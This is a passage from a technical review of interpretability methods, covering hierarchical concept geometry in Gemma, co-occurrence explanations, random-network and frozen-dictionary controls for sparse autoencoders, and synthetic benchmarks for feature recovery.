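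Golechha and colleagues' forum post gives this example with invented categories, in which three letters are "bleggs" and one of the three is a "lant". The post adds the token vectors instead of averaging them, which makes the product 1 − 3 = −2, so the example does not satisfy the theorem. Park and colleagues' definition calls for the mean. The unit vector along the sum of the three tokens has a dot product of 1/√3 with each of them, and scaling that unit vector to length 1/√3 gives the mean. The argument holds when the sum is replaced with the mean.

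Nonsense lists would also pass the log-odds test. The parent mean has the same dot product, 1/P, with every token on its list, so adding it to an activation doesn't change the relative odds of those tokens.

Whitening cannot make all of Gemma's token vectors perpendicular, because that requires at least about as many dimensions as tokens, and Gemma has 125 times as many tokens as dimensions. But random vectors in n dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. Their cosines average 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.022 for Gemma. Golechha and colleagues therefore expect made-up hierarchies to satisfy the theorem with errors of about this size. If the lists are nested, a cosine of 0.02 between a parent and the child-minus-parent difference is not evidence of a hierarchy.

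### What the shuffled control rules out

Gemma's token vectors are not random, however, and Park and colleagues ran a control for this objection. They shuffled the vectors among the tokens and left the WordNet lists unchanged. "Dog" was still on the lists for "mammal" and "animal", but it now had an arbitrary token's vector. The control therefore tests nested lists whose vectors have nothing in common, much like the nonsense categories.

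| Test | Gemma's vectors | Shuffled vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Projection of held-out words onto the concept vector | Near 1 | Near 0 |
| Cosine between parent and child − parent, all words | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| The same cosine, with a separate 70% sample of words for each concept | Near 0 | About −0.2 |
| Cosine between sibling concepts, such as mammal and bird | Well above 0 | Near 0 |

The second row confirms the critics' point. When the estimates use all the words, the right angles appear whether or not the categories are meaningful, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and derive it for random vectors in an appendix.

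In the third row they sampled parent and child independently, so the parent's sample was missing some of the child's words. The value of −0.2 is close to what perpendicular tokens would give. The parent's sample has 0.7P tokens and the child's has 0.7C, with 0.49C in both on average. The dot product of the two means is still 1/P, but the parent's squared length rises to 1.43/P. The cosine is then −0.24 if the child list is half as long as the parent's and −0.16 if it is a quarter as long. Gemma's own vectors stayed near 0, which could not have happened if the words on each list were unrelated, so the words on a WordNet list must share a component large enough to appear in any 70% of them.

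The random-parent control is less useful. Two unrelated concepts have nearly perpendicular vectors, and if these are equally long, their difference has a cosine of about −0.71 with the vector subtracted. The control therefore shows that high dimension alone does not produce a cosine of 0. But a random parent also lacks the nesting, so the control cannot separate the effect of nesting from the effect of meaning.

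The shuffle is also limited because it breaks up all groups of related words at once. For example, suppose the bird words cluster around one vector of length one and the furniture words around another, perpendicular to the first. A made-up parent concept, "bird or furniture", then has a vector equal to half their sum. Its dot product with the "bird" vector is 1/2 and its squared length is also 1/2, so the parent vector is perpendicular to the difference between the two vectors. Sampling 70% of the words barely changes this, because any large sample contains the same clusters. Held-out words would also project correctly. The made-up parent therefore passes the tests in the first three rows of the table, and comparing it with shuffled vectors doesn't reveal the problem.

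It would fail the test in the fourth row, because "bird" and "furniture" have nothing in common, whereas "mammal" and "bird" share a component that could represent "animal". So the similarity between siblings is the best evidence that Gemma's vectors reflect the upper levels of WordNet. A stricter control for the right-angle result would keep the lowest-level lists intact and assign them to random parents.

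An average cosine near 0 is also weaker evidence for the theorem than it seems. If each of a parent's words belongs to exactly one child, the average of the children's means, weighted by size, is the parent's mean. The dot products of the parent with the child-minus-parent differences must then average exactly 0 under the same weights, whatever the vectors are. Only the scatter of the individual values around 0 can count for or against the theorem. The cancellation is only approximate in Park and colleagues' data, because WordNet's children do not always cover their parent and the estimator is not a simple mean.

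### Word co-occurrence as a simpler cause

Some hierarchical geometry remains after the controls remove what nesting produces. Park and colleagues derive it from the requirement that a concept vector change one concept and leave others alone. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive it from how often words appear near each other.

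They compare the probability that two words occur together, P_ij, with the probability if they were independent, P_i × P_j:

M = (P_ij − P_i × P_j) / (the average of P_ij and P_i × P_j)

M is 0 for words that appear together as often as chance predicts and 0.67 for words that appear together twice as often as that. Its average over many word pairs fell steadily as the number of steps between the words in WordNet increased, roughly as 1.967 × exp(−1.235 × steps). This pattern matters because word2vec, an older model that gives every word a single vector, learns vectors whose dot products approximate M.

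In an example with four words, "bird" and "fish" are two steps apart, as are "flower" and "tree", and every animal is four steps from every plant. The formula gives dot products of 1.967 for a word with itself, 0.166 within a pair and 0.014 between pairs. The first and largest principal component weights all four words equally. The second separates the animals from the plants and has a size of 1.967 + 0.166 − 2 × 0.014 = 2.105. The last two separate "bird" from "fish" and "flower" from "tree", and each has a size of 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.801. Nava and Wyart prove that this order, from broad divisions to narrow ones, holds for any complete binary tree in which M is positive and decreases with distance.

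They checked the prediction on 15-word trees drawn from WordNet, with up to 5,000 trees for each of 21 starting concepts. In word2vec, the leading components matched the predicted ones much better than when the researchers shuffled the vectors, either across the whole vocabulary or within each tree. Gemma 2B's token vectors gave a similar result with or without whitening. The match was much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama.

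They also repeated Park and colleagues' cosine test with independent 70% samples, on Gemma and on artificial vectors built from the fitted formula alone. In both, the cosines were close to 0 for true parents but not for random parents. The theory predicts only approximate right angles, whereas under Park and colleagues' theorem they are exact for ideal concept vectors.

The artificial vectors come from a table of co-occurrences, which has no mechanism for changing "bird" to "fish" while preserving "animal". The geometry in Gemma is real in the sense that it depends on the words and survives a shuffle, but a model would probably have it even if it had learned only which words tend to appear together. The geometry is therefore poor evidence for a mechanism that handles hierarchies, though it isn't evidence against one either. Nava and Wyart say that extending their theory to the training of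 transformers remains a challenge.

Their formula also depends only on distance, which is the same from "bird" to "animal" as from "animal" to "bird". In Park and colleagues' test, the word lists specify which concept is more general. A study of how a model represents hierarchy would need to find that information in the model.

### A hierarchy fixed by definition

In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) looked for it in mathematics, where definitions determine which concepts include which. For instance, every field is a ring, but not every ring is a field. A language model wrote up to 90 short texts about each concept. Gangloff passed them through four other models and averaged each concept's activations at the last token of its texts. The concept vector was this average minus the average over all concepts.

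One analysis applied Park and colleagues' estimator, including the whitening, to 32 mathematical structures in two models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The theorem requires a cosine of 0 between the parent's vector and the child's vector minus the parent's. The cosine was −0.67 to −0.68 for true parents and −0.70 for random unrelated concepts. It would be −0.71 if the parent's and child's vectors were perpendicular and equally long. By this measure, a structure was almost as unrelated to its parent as to a structure picked at random.

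Given the proof about nested lists, it matters that the parent's word list contains the child's in WordNet, while each structure in Gangloff's data has its own texts. Gangloff's hierarchy therefore exists in the definitions but not in the samples, and nothing in the estimation pushes the cosine towards 0. Adding each structure's texts to its parent's collection should bring the cosine close to 0 without any change to the model, by the same arithmetic as for "bird or furniture".

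Gangloff's finding shows that the right angles do not carry over to another setting where the hierarchy is undisputed. It does not refute the result for Gemma's vocabulary, because Park and colleagues' theory covers single tokens at the final layer, while Gangloff used activations from inside the network and concepts whose names often take several tokens. Park and colleagues describe the geometry of internal layers as an open question.

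Gangloff's main tests used the simpler, unwhitened vectors and covered 97 structures and 520 pairs, each made up of a structure and one of its ancestors. The first test asked whether texts about a structure score higher on the vector of an ancestor than on that of an unrelated structure at the same distance in the hierarchy. The AUC, which is the share of these comparisons that come out in the predicted order, ranged from 0.49 to 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. The second test asked whether texts about a structure score relatively higher on its ancestor than the ancestor's texts do on the structure, which was true of 54 to 59% of pairs. All the confidence intervals included chance, but they were wide. One model's interval for the AUC ran from 0.43 to 0.66, so a modest effect is still possible.

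The vectors did reflect distance, since scores fell steadily as two structures got further apart. To test whether this came from the models, Gangloff repeated the analysis without neural activations, representing each text by weighted counts of its words and word pairs, compressed to 512 numbers. These word statistics showed the same fall with distance and the same chance-level results for inclusion. After Gangloff removed the part of the models' scores that word statistics could predict, the remainder no longer fell with distance. Word statistics were also better than the activations at identifying which texts were about a concept, with an AUC of 0.98 compared with 0.72 to 0.79.

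Running the same analysis on word counts from the same texts is a useful control for any claim about conceptual geometry. If the word counts produce the reported structure, the model may still contain it, but the analysis is not evidence that the model adds anything to its input.

The models represented a one-way relation that the concept vectors missed. Gangloff trained a probe to tell from a model's activations whether statements such as "x is a c" were true, where x is a mathematical object and c is a structure. The hardest cases were near misses, in which the object belongs to a parent of the structure but not to the structure, as the symmetric group S₃ is a group but not an abelian group. To test each structure, Gangloff trained the probe only on statements about the others. It separated near misses from true statements with an AUC of about 0.85 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.98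 in the larger one. The same kind of probe trained on word counts instead of activations scored 0.20, and 0.58 in an easier test that held out one object at a time instead of one structure.

The probe detects whether an object belongs to a structure, which is closely related to, but not the same as, whether one structure includes another. Even so, the concept vectors' failure is weak evidence about what the models represent. A vector that averaged activations at the object's name, in questions about whether the object belonged to a structure, did much better than the standard one, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.89 on such questions. The choice of texts and token had kept the standard vector from capturing a relation that the models represent.

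### Penalising overlap between atoms

Some SAEs are trained to have nearly perpendicular atoms. OrtSAE, for example, adds a penalty to the loss when atoms have high cosine similarity. This can counteract absorption, which tilted the "labrador" atom towards "dog" in the earlier example. If the penalty is strong enough, the network's own perpendicular features give a lower loss than the tilted atoms.

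The same penalty can distort features that overlap. Park and colleagues point out that if an SAE had latents for "animal", "mammal" and "bird", their atoms should be strongly aligned, because all three contain the animal component. They suggest instead representing "animal" and the refinements that distinguish "mammal" and "bird" from it. But even the refinements need not be perpendicular to one another. If a parent consists of three equally large and equally different children, their refinements are 120° apart.

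Suppose a network has two features 60° apart that never occur together, each with strength 1. A dictionary with these features as its atoms needs one latent per input. If the atoms are instead at right angles, with each feature 15° inside the nearer one, strengths of 0.97 on the nearer atom and 0.26 on the other still reproduce each feature exactly. The total strength rises from 1 to 1.22, so training will produce the perpendicular atoms if the penalty on overlap outweighs this increase. An analyst would see perfect reconstruction and a cosine of 0, although the features are 60° apart.

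Low cosines in such a dictionary are therefore no evidence that the network's features are orthogonal. Even without the penalty, they would be weak evidence, because random directions in 2,048 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.018. They do show that a nearly orthogonal dictionary can describe the activations with the measured reconstruction error and L0.

A higher L0 also doesn't show whether the penalty imposed the orthogonality. Spreading the atoms in the 60° example raises L0 from 1 to 2, but undoing absorption also raises it, from 1 to 1.3 when 30% of dogs are labradors, and there the orthogonal atoms are the correct ones. The firing patterns differ, because an ordinary dog activates only the "dog" latent, whereas in the 60° example both latents fire on every input that contains either feature. An analyst who finds pairs of latents that always fire together, one strongly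 and one weakly, should suspect that the penalty has pushed their atoms apart. Pairs whose atoms stay close together are better evidence about the network, because the penalty pushes atoms apart.

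## Running controls with random networks and frozen dictionaries

The nonsense word lists and shuffled token vectors were controls, which repeat an analysis where the claimed structure is missing. Controls like these help estimate a method's false-positive rate, but structure can be missing in several ways, so an analyst should choose a control based on what it removes. One control gives ordinary English text to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Another gives scrambled text, which has no grammar, to a trained network that has learned a great deal.

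### What each control removes

| Control | What it removes | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Network with random weights | Whatever training put into the weights | The text or the architecture produces the result |
| Each coordinate of the activations shuffled separately | How the coordinates vary together | Single neurons produce the result |
| Frozen dictionary | The learning of the atoms | Any large set of directions would do as well |
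| Random labels | The meaning of the labels | The classifier can memorise any labels |
| Scrambled word order | Grammar and most of the context | The words alone produce the result |

A control rules out an explanation only if the result disappears or becomes much weaker. Otherwise, the explanation remains possible but unproven.

The first control in the table goes back to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which randomised a network's weights to see whether maps of the pixels behind its decisions would change. For probes, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) gave each distinct word a random label and compared a probe's accuracy on these labels with its accuracy on the real ones.

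Accuracy on random labels depends on the network as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on randomly assigned parts of speech dropped substantially when the probes were applied to a random network instead of a trained one. A network that keeps words clearly distinct makes even arbitrary labels easy to memorise, so a small gap between real and random labels doesn't always mean that the probe alone accounts for the accuracy.

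Scrambling word order is most useful when a latent is described as tracking something complex, such as reasoning. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), 30 to 78% of the top-ranked "reasoning" features got more than half of their total activation from 30 tokens, with the percentage depending on the model, layer and data. Such a latent would probably fire on the same words in any order, even if the scrambled text contained no reasoning.

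### SAEs on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the first control on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia, a family of language models whose untrained weights are public, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on activations from five versions of these models:

- the trained model;
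- the model at step 0, before any training;
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens at the input) left in place;
- the trained model with new random noise in place of a token's embedding each time the token appears.

The last version is a negative control, since no token has a consistent vector for a latent to detect.

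Heap and colleagues scored the interpretability of 100 latents per SAE. A language model wrote an explanation of what made each latent fire, then judged whether the tokens marked in various passages fitted that explanation. In the largest model they studied, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while those for the noise version were near chance. Explained variance was also similar for the trained and randomised versions.

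The step-0 models resembled the trained ones less than the re-randomised models did, especially in the L1 norm of the codes. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because training changes the size of the weights, and their randomisation kept the trained size. A trained network can therefore look special next to a step-0 control merely because its weights are a different size.

The interpretability score was also insensitive to the quality of the SAE. On the 1-billion-parameter model, SAEs with four active latents and a dictionary only twice as wide as the activation had about the same interpretability scores as the standard SAEs, which had 32 active latents and a dictionary 64 times as wide as the activation, even though the smaller SAEs reconstructed much worse.

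In the smallest models, though, the random versions had noticeably lower interpretability scores. The clearest difference was in the range of tokens that made a latent fire. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is zero if a latent fires on only one token and rises as its activation spreads over more. Entropy increased from layer to layer in trained models, but in random models it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. The latents they show from random models each respond to a single word, such as "trainers", "papers" or "tasks", which makes them easy to explain. Only the trained models had latents that fired on many different tokens and still matched their explanations.

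Such latents are better evidence of learning than a high average score. Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that SAEs capture something extra from trained models, and claim only that the average score does not show it. They tested only one family of models.

### Why structure survives random weights

Suppose the input to a layer is already a sparse sum of features, x = Dz plus a little noise. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

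Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The random layer changes the directions from D to WD but leaves the strengths z unchanged. An SAE trained on Wx can therefore find latents that fire on the same inputs as those of an SAE trained on x. These features come from the data, not the random layer.

Multiplying by a random matrix also preserves relations between features, which matters for claims about structure. If one feature occurs only where another does, that is still true after the multiplication, so activation coverage can be just as high. A large random matrix also roughly preserves angles, with errors of about 0.02 for 2,048 outputs. A layer that has learned nothing could therefore show both nesting and near-orthogonality that were already in the input.

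Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a random two-layer network. When they compressed three sparse features into two dimensions, the data formed three arms. The arms were still visible in the network's output, with fewer points between them. In a larger test, SAEs could represent the network's outputs sparsely even when the inputs were Gaussian noise. A random network may therefore create some apparent sparsity as well as preserve sparsity already in the text. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

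The outcome of the control also depends on the data. Heap and colleagues cite experiments on chess in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. They suggest that many concepts in language are already sparse in the text, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found something similar for images. When only one of several objects in an image determined the label, saliency methods highlighted that object in trained networks and gave visibly different maps for random ones. So a method that fails the control on one data set may pass it on another where the network has to learn the relevant structure in training.

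A single random network is a weak basis for a statistical claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a study in which a standard analysis found brain activity in a dead fish, proposes random networks as the null hypothesis of a formal test. In a simple version, the analyst scores N random networks and counts the number r that do at least as well as the trained one:

p = (r + 1) / (N + 1)

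With one random network, the p-value can't fall below 0.5, and reaching 0.05 requires at least 19 random networks. The paper calls passing such a test "a low bar" because several incompatible explanations may all pass.

### Checking the control itself

In *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?*, Neeraj and Sarkar (2026) studied a network that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. They trained SAEs on the network's activations, on activations from an untrained copy, and on real activations with each of the 128 coordinates shuffled separately. Explained variance was 0.94 to 0.99 for the trained network, 0.96 to 0.99 for the untrained copy and 0.84 to 0.98 for the shuffled data. Because these ranges overlap, explained variance could not show what the network had learned.

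They then tested whether individual latents affected the network's output. For each latent, they subtracted its contribution from the activations, ran the rest of the network and measured how much the output changed. They first compared this change with the effect of random directions drawn evenly from the whole space. Such a test should pass about 5% of ordinary latents, but it passed 9 to 63%, probably because the network uses only a small part of the space. At its final stage, 17 of 128 principal components contain 99.99% of the variance, so most random directions hardly affect the output and almost any latent looks important by comparison.

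Neeraj and Sarkar replaced this control with two stricter ones and required a latent to beat both. The first uses random directions that follow the covariance of the activations. The second uses latents from the shuffled SAEs that fire about as often as the latent being tested. Before applying the test to the trained network, they ran it on control latents, and only 0.1 to 1.1% passed. The table shows the results at the later of the two layers they tested, along with results from a test of whether a latent tracks known physical quantities.

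| Test | Trained network | Shuffled activations | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affects the output | 7.5% | 0.37% | 0.27% |
| Tracks a known quantity | 14.8% | 4.1% | 0.05% |

The second row shows why one control may not be enough. Someone who used only the untrained network as a control would credit almost all of the 14.8% to learned features, but the shuffled data show that individual coordinates of the trained network can account for a good part of it.

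The results also support the claim that latents across the trained network's dictionary were more often meaningful, but they don't establish that any particular latent was. Of 12,211 latents, 917 passed the test of effects on the output, compared with about 45 expected from the rate for shuffled data. However, after Neeraj and Sarkar corrected for the number of latents tested, none passed all their criteria, which also required a latent to reappear in another training run.

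In their work, scrambling an input also harmed the network at least as much as removing it. Setting every particle's mass to zero lowered the network's accuracy by 0.106, while swapping the masses among the particles of each jet, which attached them to the wrong particles, lowered it by 0.115. Scrambled text may likewise mislead a network, so a result that disappears when text is scrambled might have depended on grammar or just on the network receiving the kind of text it was trained on.

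### Freezing half of the SAE

A random network shows what an SAE finds when the network has learned nothing. Korznikov and colleagues, whose artificial data showed that good reconstruction can hide poor recovery of features, also asked what happens when the dictionary learns little from a trained network. They used three baselines:

- *Frozen decoder.* The atoms are random directions that never change, while the encoder trains as usual.
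- *Frozen encoder.* The encoder's directions are random and fixed, while its thresholds and the atoms train as usual.
- *Soft-frozen decoder.* The atoms start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

They trained these and ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens, using layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. The dictionaries had 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. They then compared the two kinds of SAE on explained variance, how accurately a language model could predict a latent's firing from a written explanation, the accuracy of a probe that used only the latent most relevant to a concept, and causal editing. In causal editing, the researchers replace some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and check whether the model changes the country but not, say, the language spoken there.

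Their headline comparison, all from layer 12 of Gemma, combines different baselines.

| Test | Fully trained | Baseline | Which baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | Soft-frozen decoder, JumpReLU |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 | Soft-frozen decoder, BatchTopK |
| Probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 | Frozen decoder, BatchTopK |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | Soft-frozen decoder, BatchTopK |

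No single baseline did this well on every measure. The BatchTopK SAE with a frozen decoder that scored 0.69 on probing explained only 57% of the variance and scored 0.55 on causal editing. Its decoder directions also reflected the data, because Korznikov and colleagues drew them from the covariance of the real activations. When the directions were drawn uniformly from the whole space, the probing score fell to 0.67. The soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE scored 0.66 on probing. With a frozen encoder, the SAE explained 48% of the variance, and only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7.

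The scores need comparing with what a useless dictionary would get. Chance is 0.5 for probing and interpretability, so the frozen decoder's 0.69 is about 87% of the way from chance to the trained score. An edit that did nothing would also score about 0.5 on causal editing, because the score averages how often the target attribute changes (about 0 in this case) and how often the others stay the same (about 1). On Llama, one baseline explained none of the variance and scored exactly chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE of the same design. The test therefore barely separates a good dictionary from a useless one on Llama. It does separate them on layer 12 of Gemma, where the trained SAE scored 0.72 and the frozen decoder scored 0.55, only slightly above 0.5.

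The fully trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, with three training runs per condition. It was also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. The other probing and editing comparisons are weak evidence of equal performance, because a modest difference can easily go undetected with only three runs.

### How random is a soft-frozen dictionary?

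Three of the four headline figures come from the soft-frozen decoder, so what they mean depends on how much that decoder can learn. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature's direction lying within reach of any atom is below 10⁻³¹⁵. No atom is therefore likely to turn all the way to a typical feature, though atoms can still turn a long way towards one.

A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37°. In 2,304 dimensions, a random atom starts nearly perpendicular to any given target. If it turns 37° towards the target, its cosine with the target rises from about 0 to sin 37°, which is 0.6. Among 73,728 atoms, the closest one starts at a cosine of about 0.09 and can reach about 0.67 with the same turn.

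Several atoms can do better together. Suppose m atoms have each turned as far as possible towards the same feature. Each consists of 0.6 of the feature and 0.8 of its own random direction, and the random parts are nearly perpendicular to one another. When the atoms are added together with the best equal strengths, the share of the feature's squared length left unexplained is

0.64 / (0.64 + 0.36m)

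One atom explains 36% of the feature, four together explain 69%, and ten explain 85%. An SAE with 160 active latents per token can activate groups of this size.

Korznikov and colleagues also varied the limit. The table shows their results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma alongside the largest turn each limit allows.

| Minimum cosine with the start | Largest turn | Cosine reachable from a right angle | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
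|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0° | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| None (fully trained) | Any | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise how little probing and causal editing scores fall when the limit tightens from 0.80 to 0.95. The comparison between 0.95 and fully frozen is more revealing, because letting the atoms turn by up to 18° provides about 60% of the gain in explained variance from full training and 75% of the gain in causal editing. Small movements of the atoms therefore matter a great deal, and a soft-frozen dictionary is partly trained.

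Probing is an exception to this pattern because it uses only the latents' strengths, which the encoder computes, and the encoder can still learn when the decoder is frozen or soft-frozen. Interpretability scores likewise depend on when a latent fires, not on where its atom points. A high score on either test shows that an SAE can do well with random or restricted atoms, but not that random latents are interpretable. Freezing the encoder is a fairer test of that, and it gave much lower interpretability scores.

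### An insensitive metric or an empty dictionary

When a trained SAE and a baseline get the same score, the metric may be insensitive or the SAE may have learned nothing useful. The equal scores show only that the metric doesn't distinguish the two dictionaries. A good score is then about as probable for a baseline as for a dictionary of real features, so it isn't evidence for or against the SAE having found real features. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs.

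Independent evidence suggests that some metrics are poor. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) scored SAEs on a standard set of benchmarks as they trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Two of the benchmarks delete selected latents and measure how specifically this affects a classifier. With 500 latents deleted, both scores fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

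Chanin also ran the same tests repeatedly on one fixed SAE. On the single-latent probing test, a difference between two single-run scores was reliable only if it was at least 0.035. The gap in Korznikov and colleagues' comparison, 0.69 versus 0.72, is smaller, although averaging over three runs makes smaller gaps detectable.

To show that learning the dictionary matters, researchers need a task on which a random dictionary does badly. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) provides one, which is to find an item's counterpart, for example in formal mathematics or in another language, by comparing sparse codes. The paper replaced the SAE's encoder with a random one that had the same 131,072 features, the same sparsity and the same extra weight on rare features. The trained SAE was significantly better in 16 of 17 comparisons and tied in the other.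 On formal mathematics, it scored 0.10 to 0.55 higher in mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct item always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. On the main tasks, the random codes also did worse than the original activations.

The threshold for attributing the method's success to sparsity and rarity alone was set in advance, so it could not be moved afterwards. The result shows that the learned encoder captures something useful that a random one doesn't, but not that each latent corresponds to a feature of the network, because a group of latents could match items well even if none of them were meaningful individually.

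Korznikov and colleagues recommend testing new SAE designs by training all three baselines on the same data, repeating the runs, and comparing the SAE with the baselines on each metric separately. Others have begun to use these baselines. For example, *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes 18 SAEs with frozen decoders alongside 90 ordinary ones.

### Using SAEs to find unknown concepts

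Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, defend SAEs mainly against earlier studies in which SAEs did worse than simple methods at detecting a given concept or steering a model towards it. In one study, classifiers trained on SAE latents failed to beat classifiers trained directly on the activations across 113 tasks. In such tasks the researcher already knows the concept, and other methods can use it directly. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are more useful when the concept is unknown, because they supply a manageable list of candidates.

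In one of their examples, researchers look for what makes people click on news headlines. They train an SAE on vectors that represent the headlines, select the latents that predict clicks and have a language model describe them. Each description becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests get more clicks". The researchers can then test the hypothesis by labeling headlines for that concept directly, without using the latent. An unreliable latent therefore does less harm here than in a detector, because the test can expose a bad hypothesis.

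This is a good answer to the complaint that latents are unreliable, but it doesn't show whether the SAE had to learn anything. A frozen dictionary also produces a long list of candidates, some of which will describe real patterns. The control is to repeat the whole search with a frozen dictionary of the same size and sparsity, and count how many hypotheses survive testing. Peng and colleagues report that the SAE produced more statistically significant hypotheses than searches without one, such as those using the original text vectors, topic models or prompting. Those comparisons show that the SAE is useful, but a comparison with a frozen dictionary would show how much of the benefit comes from learned atoms.

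The check must also use new headlines. If a researcher screens 10,000 latents at a 1% significance level, about 100 will seem to predict clicks even if none does. Labelling the same headlines again would reproduce many of these false positives.

Testing claims about the network itself takes more than labelled text. Peng and colleagues' other main example is a language model that seemed to choose the rhyme "rabbit" before it wrote the line ending in it. The researchers who studied that model confirmed this by intervening on the network. Labels could have shown that the text contained the rhyme, but not that the network had planned it.

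Labels also can't show that a network represents a hierarchy. Suppose an SAE places "labrador" under "dog", and an analyst checks this by labelling thousands of passages. The labels would agree with the hierarchy whatever the network represents, because labradors are dogs. To attribute the hierarchy to the network, the analyst has to show that the hierarchy weakens when the network's weights are random, and that changing the "dog" part of an activation affects how the network handles labradors.

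## Testing a method on data whose structure is known

A random network can show that a result doesn't depend on training, but not whether a dictionary is correct, because nobody knows the true features of a language model. Researchers therefore also test SAEs on artificial activations whose features they chose themselves. These tests can measure how often a method reports a structure that is there and how often it reports one that isn't, which are the two rates in the likelihood ratio. Almost all published tests measure only the first rate.

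### Building the data

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, provide a large generator for such tests. Its standard data set shows what an experimenter has to decide.

1. *Directions.* There are 16,384 features, each a random direction in 768 dimensions, pushed apart slightly to reduce overlap. The average cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbour is about 0.15.
2. *Frequencies.* The most common feature is present on about 40% of inputs and the rarest on 0.05%, with a long tail of rare features.
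3. *Relations.* Of the features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees. Each parent has four children, and each tree has three levels below its root. A child can be present only with its parent, siblings never occur together, and a child's strength rises with its parent's.
4. *Correlations.* Weak random correlations make some features tend to occur together.
5. *Activations.* Each activation is the sum of the features present, scaled by their strengths, plus a fixed offset. An average of 34 features are present at once.

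The SAE trains on 200 million of these activations and never sees the true directions.

Seemingly minor details of the test data can decide the result. When Bhalla and colleagues built their data from circles, spirals and other manifolds, they rescaled the shapes to similar sizes. Otherwise, the SAE would have used most of its capacity on the large spirals and treated the small circles as noise.

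### Matching atoms to features

After training, the experimenter computes the cosine between every atom and every true feature. The simplest score for each feature is its cosine with the closest atom, but this can count the same atom several times. Suppose two features are at right angles, and the dictionary has one atom halfway between them and another perpendicular to both. The closest-atom score is 0.71 for each feature. If each atom can match only one feature, the scores are 0.71 and 0, and the average falls to 0.35. SynthSAEBench finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total cosine and reports the average cosine, which it calls the mean correlation coefficient, or MCC.

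An average cosine also needs a baseline. With 3,200 random atoms in 100 dimensions, the closest atom to any given feature has a cosine of about 0.35, so a score of 0.35 would not be evidence of learning. Counting the features that have an atom with a cosine above a high threshold, such as 0.8 or 0.95, avoids this problem because random atoms almost never get that close.

An atom can match a feature's direction even when its latent fires on the wrong inputs, so SynthSAEBench also computes an F1 score for each latent by comparing the inputs it fires on with the inputs that contain the matching feature.

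Relations between features need a separate score. An experimenter who has built a tree of features into the data can count how many of the true parent-child links a method finds and how many of the links it reports are false. Even a low error rate can produce many false links, because there are so many possible pairs. A dictionary of 4,096 latents has about 16.8 million ordered pairs. If its latents perfectly matched the 4,096 most common features in the standard data set, 3,968 of those pairs would be true links. A method that found all of them and wrongly accepted one in a thousand of the other pairs would report about 16,800 false links, so fewer than a fifth of the links it reported would be true. SynthSAEBench scores directions and firings but not links, so it can't detect this error.

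### Good reconstruction with few features found

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, using settings that favored the SAEs by matching the data. Each SAE had 3,200 latents, the same as the number of features, and an L0 of 20, equal to the average number of features present. In one version of the data all the features were equally common, and in the other their frequencies ranged from about 6% of inputs down to three in a million.

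| SAE design | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, varied frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

With equal frequencies, the three unsuccessful designs still explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features matched an atom with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK solved the same problem almost perfectly. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to TopK's strict limit on the number of active atoms for every input, which leaves training less room to find other ways of reconstructing the data.

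When the features varied in frequency, the SAEs found almost only the most common ones. An SAE can miss most of the features with little effect on its reconstruction error, because the most common 8% account for about 55% of all occurrences and the most common 43% account for about 99%. TopK found roughly five times as many features as the others but explained about the same share of the variance.

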